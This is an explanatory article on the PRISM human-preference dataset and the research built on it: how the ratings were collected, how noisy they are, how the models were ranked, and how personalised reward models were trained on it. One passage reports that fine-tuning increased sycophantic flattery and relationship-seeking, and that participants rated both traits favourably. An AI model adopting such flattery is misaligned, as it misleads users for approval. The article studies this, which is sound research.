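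Training on ratings helped, but three quarters of the gain came from the pooled model. Knowing who gave each rating added about 1.5 points out of 100, a difference that was statistically significant in the ratings but not in the final rankings. The difference may be small because people want much the same things from a chatbot, or because about 49 scores per person are too few to learn what makes someone different. The researchers also suggest that the pooled model may have already adapted to individuals indirectly. If people returned to the topics they had discussed in 2023, their prompts alone would indicate what they liked.

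Fine-tuning also had drawbacks. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to score the responses for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, by 0.50 points, and attempts to form a relationship with the user by 0.63. Participants favored both traits, even after the researchers controlled for response length. They favored specific, concrete answers more strongly, and fine-tuning had increased those as well.

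Surveys can reveal preferences that ratings miss, because ratings show what pleases people within a few minutes. A participant who asked in the survey for a model that challenges them may still give a higher score to one that agrees, and a developer would learn of the problem only from the survey answer. Participants rated personalisation based on their stated preferences or ratings at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for methods that infer things about them from demographics, chat history, psychological traits or physical reactions.

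All these results come from the third or so of the original sample who chose to return. They may have enjoyed the first study more than those who didn't, and their preferences may have been more stable.

### Can a profile stand in for the person?

Some researchers use PRISM profiles to replace participants. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) had GPT-4o play the 1,500 participants and judge pairs of responses, which produced about 110,000 artificial preferences. This is far cheaper than asking people, but it assumes that a model can predict people's preferences from their profiles.

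Kirk and colleagues tested this assumption in *PRISM-X*. They gave GPT-4o each returning participant's demographics, system string and self-description, and had it rank the same four models. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of model pairs that two rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the six possible pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and random ones average 0.

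| Who ranked the models | Rank correlation with the participant | Pairs in the same order, out of six | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 3.7 | 40% |
| GPT-4o, after holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 3.3 | 32% |
| The participant, going by their own ratings | 0.57 | 4.7 | 69% |

Guessing would get three pairs right and find the favourite a quarter of the time. The simulated participants did only slightly better, even though their combined rankings matched the human ones almost perfectly. They can therefore help a developer find out which model is more popular overall, but they are of little help with personalisation, which depends on knowing what a particular person wants.

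The benchmark of 0.57 is demanding because it compares two judgements that the same person made of the same conversations in one sitting. But the simulations also had faults that the demanding benchmark doesn't explain. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as best 45% of the time and the model listed last 7% of the time, although the order was random. It tended to discuss safe policy questions such as universal basic income, while real participants brought up abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict. GPT-4o was already an old model when the study came out, and Kirk and colleagues note that researchers have since built more advanced simulators, which the study did not test.

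## How the conversations were run and rated

After the survey, participants moved to a chat website, where Kirk and colleagues asked each of them to hold six conversations.

### One conversation, step by step

The participant first chose one of three types of conversation:

- **Unguided:** about anything at all.
- **Values guided:** about something important to the participant or that represents their values, such as work, religion, family or politics.
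- **Controversy guided:** about something on which people in the participant's community, culture or country would disagree.

Suppose a participant chooses the third type and asks whether Britain should rejoin the EU. The website sends the question to four of the 21 models, drawn at random, and shows all the answers together without naming the models. Under each answer is a slider that runs from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The participant reads that there are no right or wrong ratings and moves each slider. The software records each position as a score from 1 to 100 but hides the number, as in the survey, so that earlier scores do not influence later ones. In this example the scores are 84, 80, 72 and 30.

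The model that scored 84 continues alone. It answers each new message twice, and the participant scores both answers. The two answers differ because a language model picks its words partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature. Every conversation needed at least two turns, and participants were asked to vary the length between two and ten. The longest conversation had 22 turns, and the average one took about nine minutes. At the end, participants rated the attributes described earlier and wrote a comment, averaging 29 words, on what had been good, bad or missing.

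People scored answers from different models in the opening turn, then scored two answers from their highest-rated model in each later turn. The later scores make up 56% of the file (38,322 of 68,371), and they are higher and closer together, as one would expect once people have picked a favourite. A model's average over the whole file is inflated because its later scores come only from people who had rated it best. Kirk and colleagues use only opening turns when they compare models.

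### The 21 models

The researchers chose the models in October 2023. Twelve were commercial, and nine were open models, which anyone could download. The researchers took most of the open models from the top of Chatbot Arena's public leaderboard.

| Provider | Models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2, Claude 2.1, Claude Instant |
| Cohere | Command, Command Light, Command Nightly |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo |
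| Aleph Alpha | Luminous Extended, Luminous Supreme |
| Google | PaLM 2 |
| Open models, through Hugging Face | Llama 2 (7B, 13B and 70B), Falcon 7B, Flan-T5 XXL, Guanaco 33B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 12B, Zephyr 7B |

The comparison between models was not quite even. Some models, including Aleph Alpha's, could follow instructions but had no training in conversation, and the commercial providers may have added their own hidden instructions. The researchers set the temperature to 1.0 for every model, so that two answers to the same message would differ noticeably.

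The researchers also told every model to keep its answers to around 50 words, partly to reduce the burden on participants and partly to stop length from affecting the ratings. Most answers were longer, with a mean of 89 words and a median of 71. A separate hard limit cut some answers off mid-sentence. Claude 2 once mentioned its word limit to a participant despite being instructed not to.

All 1,995 responses missing from the dataset belong to opening turns, in which participants scored 30,049 answers. The later turns are complete.

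### What people talked about

Participants were supposed to hold two conversations of each type, but they held 3,113 unguided, 2,460 values guided and 2,438 controversy guided conversations. The website showed how many conversations a person had finished but not how many of each type, so some people probably lost count. Others misunderstood the instructions or had technical trouble.

To see what people discussed, Kirk and colleagues converted each opening prompt into numbers representing its meaning, then used a program to group similar prompts. This produced 22 topics covering about 70% of the prompts. Controversy guided prompts were more often about abortion, gender and LGBTQ+ identity, or the Israel–Palestine conflict. Values guided prompts were more often about relationships, religion or finding a job, and unguided prompts about popular culture, cooking or travel. Climate change was the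 only topic with no significant link to conversation type. Most participants held conversations of all three types, so the differences cannot come only from different people choosing different types.

Identity had less influence on which topics people raised. For each topic, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted whether a prompt belonged to it from the conversation type and the person's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion. Of the 638 demographic effects they tested, 73 were significant at the 99% level, compared with about six expected by chance. For instance, women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and people in almost every region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. But the regressions explained an average of 3% of the variation (R² = 0.03), including the effect of conversation type.

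A low R² is normal when the outcome is rare, and it can occur even when groups differ greatly. For example, about 20% of non-binary participants' prompts were about gender and LGBTQ+ issues, compared with 3.6% of all prompts. Even so, a person's identity is a weak predictor of what they will ask next.

The conversation types differ so much in topic that a group with more unguided conversations might seem to prefer different models when it had only asked different questions. The balanced subset corrects for this. The researchers kept everyone who had at least one conversation of each type, then kept either one or two of each type per person, which left 1,246 people. The paper's text gives 6,669 conversations, but the codebook and an appendix table both give 6,696. Adding the 1,315 conversations that the codebook lists outside the subset to 6,696 gives the full 8,011, so the text appears to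 have two digits swapped. If the researchers followed their rule exactly, 986 people contributed six conversations and 260 contributed three.

### The case for a slider

Kirk and colleagues gave three reasons for using a slider instead of asking participants which answer was best.

A slider records the strength of a preference. A score of 84 barely beats 80 but easily beats 30, and a ranking would lose that difference. However, a gap of 54 points may not mean the same thing to two people. If one participant's scores are mostly above 70 and another's are mostly below 20, the second may be a harsher judge, or the models may serve that person badly. Rescaling everyone's scores to the same average would correct for harshness, but it would also hide any bad service. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations with their data. Raw and rescaled scores still ranked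 the models in the same order.

Scores can also be converted into rankings, but not the reverse. The resulting ranking may differ from the one a person would have given directly. Someone moving four sliders may leave two answers three points apart without preferring either, whereas someone who has to choose will look for a difference.

The remaining reason, that a slider encourages people to be subjective, seems the weakest. Telling people that there are no right or wrong answers also encourages this, and the researchers could have said so just as easily before a ranking. A slider also takes more effort than a ranking, and some participants seem to have avoided that effort. The scores cluster at the two ends of the scale, 1 and 100, and at the starting position, 50, so a 50 can mean "average" or that the participant didn't move the slider.

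### How noisy the scores are

Duplicate answers in the dataset provide a test of the rating slider. Sometimes two models gave one participant exactly the same answer, usually because they came from the same family, such as Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, so any gap between the two scores is noise. Kirk and colleagues found 44 such cases, with an average gap of 5.8 points. In 40 other cases, different people scored the same answer to the same prompt, and the average gap between the highest and lowest scores was 35.4 points. Eight people who said hello and received "Hello! How can I assist you today?" gave that answer scores ranging from 21 to 100.

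The identical answers appeared side by side in nearly all the 44 cases, so the 5.8 mainly reflects how precisely people place a slider, not whether they would give the same score a week later. The 35.4 combines differences in taste with differences in how people use the scale, and many of the cases are greetings, on which few people have strong views. Still, in these few cases, two people scoring the same answer agreed no better than two people scoring unrelated answers would. If scores followed a bell curve with the dataset's standard deviation of 29.3, two scores picked at random would differ by about 33 points on average.

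The smaller number helps to decide when one answer has really beaten another. Half of the gaps between identical answers were 1 point or less and three quarters were 6.25 or less, while a few large ones pulled up the average. A tie margin of 5 to 10 points, which Kirk and colleagues recommend, therefore treats most accidental gaps as ties. Applied to the four example scores, it gives these results:

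| Pair | Gap | Result with a margin of 5 | Result with a margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 and 80 | 4 | tie | tie |
| 84 and 72 | 12 | 84 wins | 84 wins |
| 84 and 30 | 54 | 84 wins | 84 wins |
| 80 and 72 | 8 | 80 wins | tie |
| 80 and 30 | 50 | 80 wins | 80 wins |
| 72 and 30 | 42 | 72 wins | 72 wins |

The conversion loses the strength of each preference, which was the reason for using a slider, because a win by 8 points now counts as much as a win by 54. With a margin of 10, the first answer ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first beats the third, which can't happen in an ordinary ranking. A wider margin also discards real but mild preferences.

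Kirk and colleagues write that, in hindsight, it might have been smarter to have participants rank the answers, or both rate and rank them. The natural test supports collecting both. One person's scores for answers seen together are fairly precise, so the slider records information that a ranking would lose. A ranking would add a comparison that doesn't depend on how generously each person scores. Collecting both would have meant more work for participants, but the researchers did so in the PRISM-X follow-up.

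### Free choice of topic and the model rankings

Participants chose their own topics, which makes the conversations more like ordinary chatbot use but means that few people judged the same text. Kirk and colleagues found 273 groups of nearly identical opening prompts. With an average of 3.77 prompts per group, these groups contain about 13% of all prompts. The paper reports this share as 3.4%, but that figure is the number of groups divided by the number of prompts. Even when prompts nearly matched, the models usually worded their answers differently, so there are only 40 cases in which different people rated identical text.

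The effects of person, topic and model are therefore hard to separate. Drawing the models at random partly solves this, because each model gets roughly the same mix of people and questions, and an overall ranking of the models is fair in that sense. Comparing groups of people is still as risky as in the welfare experiment, because the groups may have chosen different topics.

To rank the models, the researchers imagined a community that always has one favourite. At each step, a challenger drawn at random from the other 20 models replaces the favourite with a probability equal to the share of their direct comparisons that the challenger won. After many steps, each model's score is the share of time it has been the favourite. Unlike Elo ratings, which are used in chess, these scores don't depend on the order of the comparisons.

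Cohere's Command had the highest average win rate, 71% across its match-ups. The ranking varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial topics and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. The ranking also seemed to vary by region. PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, the smallest Llama 2 fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa.

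The shifts by conversation type are based on 2,232 conversations of each type, but the regional shifts are much less certain because few participants were born in Asia or Africa. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 people, the top ten models scored almost the same, so chance alone could move a model several places. The middle of the ranking also changed with the tie margin and the method of calculation.

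The results also differed from Chatbot Arena's. For the 14 models that appear in both, Kirk and colleagues drew 80 comparisons per pair of models from each dataset and ranked them with the same method. OpenAI's models did significantly worse in PRISM, while open models such as Zephyr and Pythia did better. Likely causes include PRISM's focus on values instead of coding, its different participants and its payments to them. Since all of these differed at once, the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

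An answer's style played some part in its score. In a regression on all 30,049 opening answers, every extra 100 characters was associated with a score 2.7 points higher, so models that ignored the 50-word instruction had an advantage. Numbered or bulleted lists were associated with 7 more points, refusals with 9 fewer, and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" with 2 fewer. When at least one model refused, participants chose one that had not refused 73% of the time. With one refusal among four answers, a random choice would avoid it 75% of the time, so the 73% figure is weaker evidence of a preference against refusals than it appears. All these features together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

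### Training reward models on PRISM

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a pair of PRISM responses as its running example. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5 named Jacob Zuma, and GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between the two rewards matters, so a harsh rater and a generous one who prefer the same answers provide the same training data. Using pairs therefore removes one of the slider's main weaknesses, that people use the scale differently, but it also discards how strongly they preferred an answer.

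Researchers have turned the scores into training data in different ways. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) forms every possible pair within a turn and drops pairs whose scores are less than 10% apart, the upper end of the recommended margin. After further filtering for data suited to personalisation, 723 users remain. *PEARL* (2026) keeps the scores as numbers but uses only turns with four answers and a spread of more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That leaves 5,011 interactions, or 18.5% of the total. Only the 8,011 opening turns could have had four answers, so the loss is smaller than the percentage suggests. But the spread requirement excludes people who felt much the same about all four answers, and their indifference may have been genuine.

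Reward models trained on PRISM beat chance by a moderate amount. *PEBS* (2026) trained one on pairs from PRISM and tested it on 278 people whose ratings were not used in training. It predicted the preferred answer in 64.0% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The study used 26,876 pairs in all, close to one per interaction. If its developers did form one pair per interaction, about 70% of the pairs compare two versions of one model's answer, which are especially hard to tell apart. *P-GenRM* (2026), a method that adapts to individual users and to groups of similar users, reached about 65%, the best of the methods compared in that study. The two studies used different test data, so the one-point difference is weak evidence about the value of personalisation.

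Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested that value directly. Their reward model gives person u's reward for response y to prompt x as:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w + d_u)

Here e(x, y) is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, and V is a small set of qualities the model has learned to detect. The weights w measure how much people in general care about each quality, and d_u measures how person u differs from them. If PRISM's ratings reflect stable individual tastes, weights fitted to one person should predict that person's other choices better than weights fitted to somebody else. On PRISM, the difference in accuracy was about zero.

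The method can find individual tastes when they are strong enough. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Weaker or more complicated tastes could still be present in the original data. The developers of an earlier method, LoRe, had reported higher accuracies, but correspondence with them indicated that a bug in preparing the data had affected those figures.

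People disagree by 35 points about the same answer, yet modelling their individual tastes doesn't improve predictions. Part of the disagreement is probably that some people rate more harshly than others, which has no effect when two answers are compared as a pair. The rest may depend on the topic or the person's mood, or there may be too few ratings to learn from. In *One Adapts to Any* (2026), the 1,287 PRISM users had about six conversations each, while the 40 users in the paper's other dataset, of Reddit summaries, had about 3,750 labelled pairs each.

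More data per person might not be enough, though. Eldagla and colleagues ran the same test on Community Alignment, a newer dataset with 15,000 participants in five countries. They used 200 people with a median of 225 pairs each, roughly ten times as many per person as in PRISM. Removing the individual weights changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the weights didn't improve accuracy even for people with at least 200 pairs.

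Another possible cause is the set of answers participants could choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced Community Alignment, argues that standard ways of collecting feedback cannot teach a model certain preferences, however many people take part. For example, if all four answers to a question about abortion are neutral, a participant who wants the model to take a side cannot show it. PRISM used 21 models partly to get more variety, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that developers had already tuned these models to particular norms.
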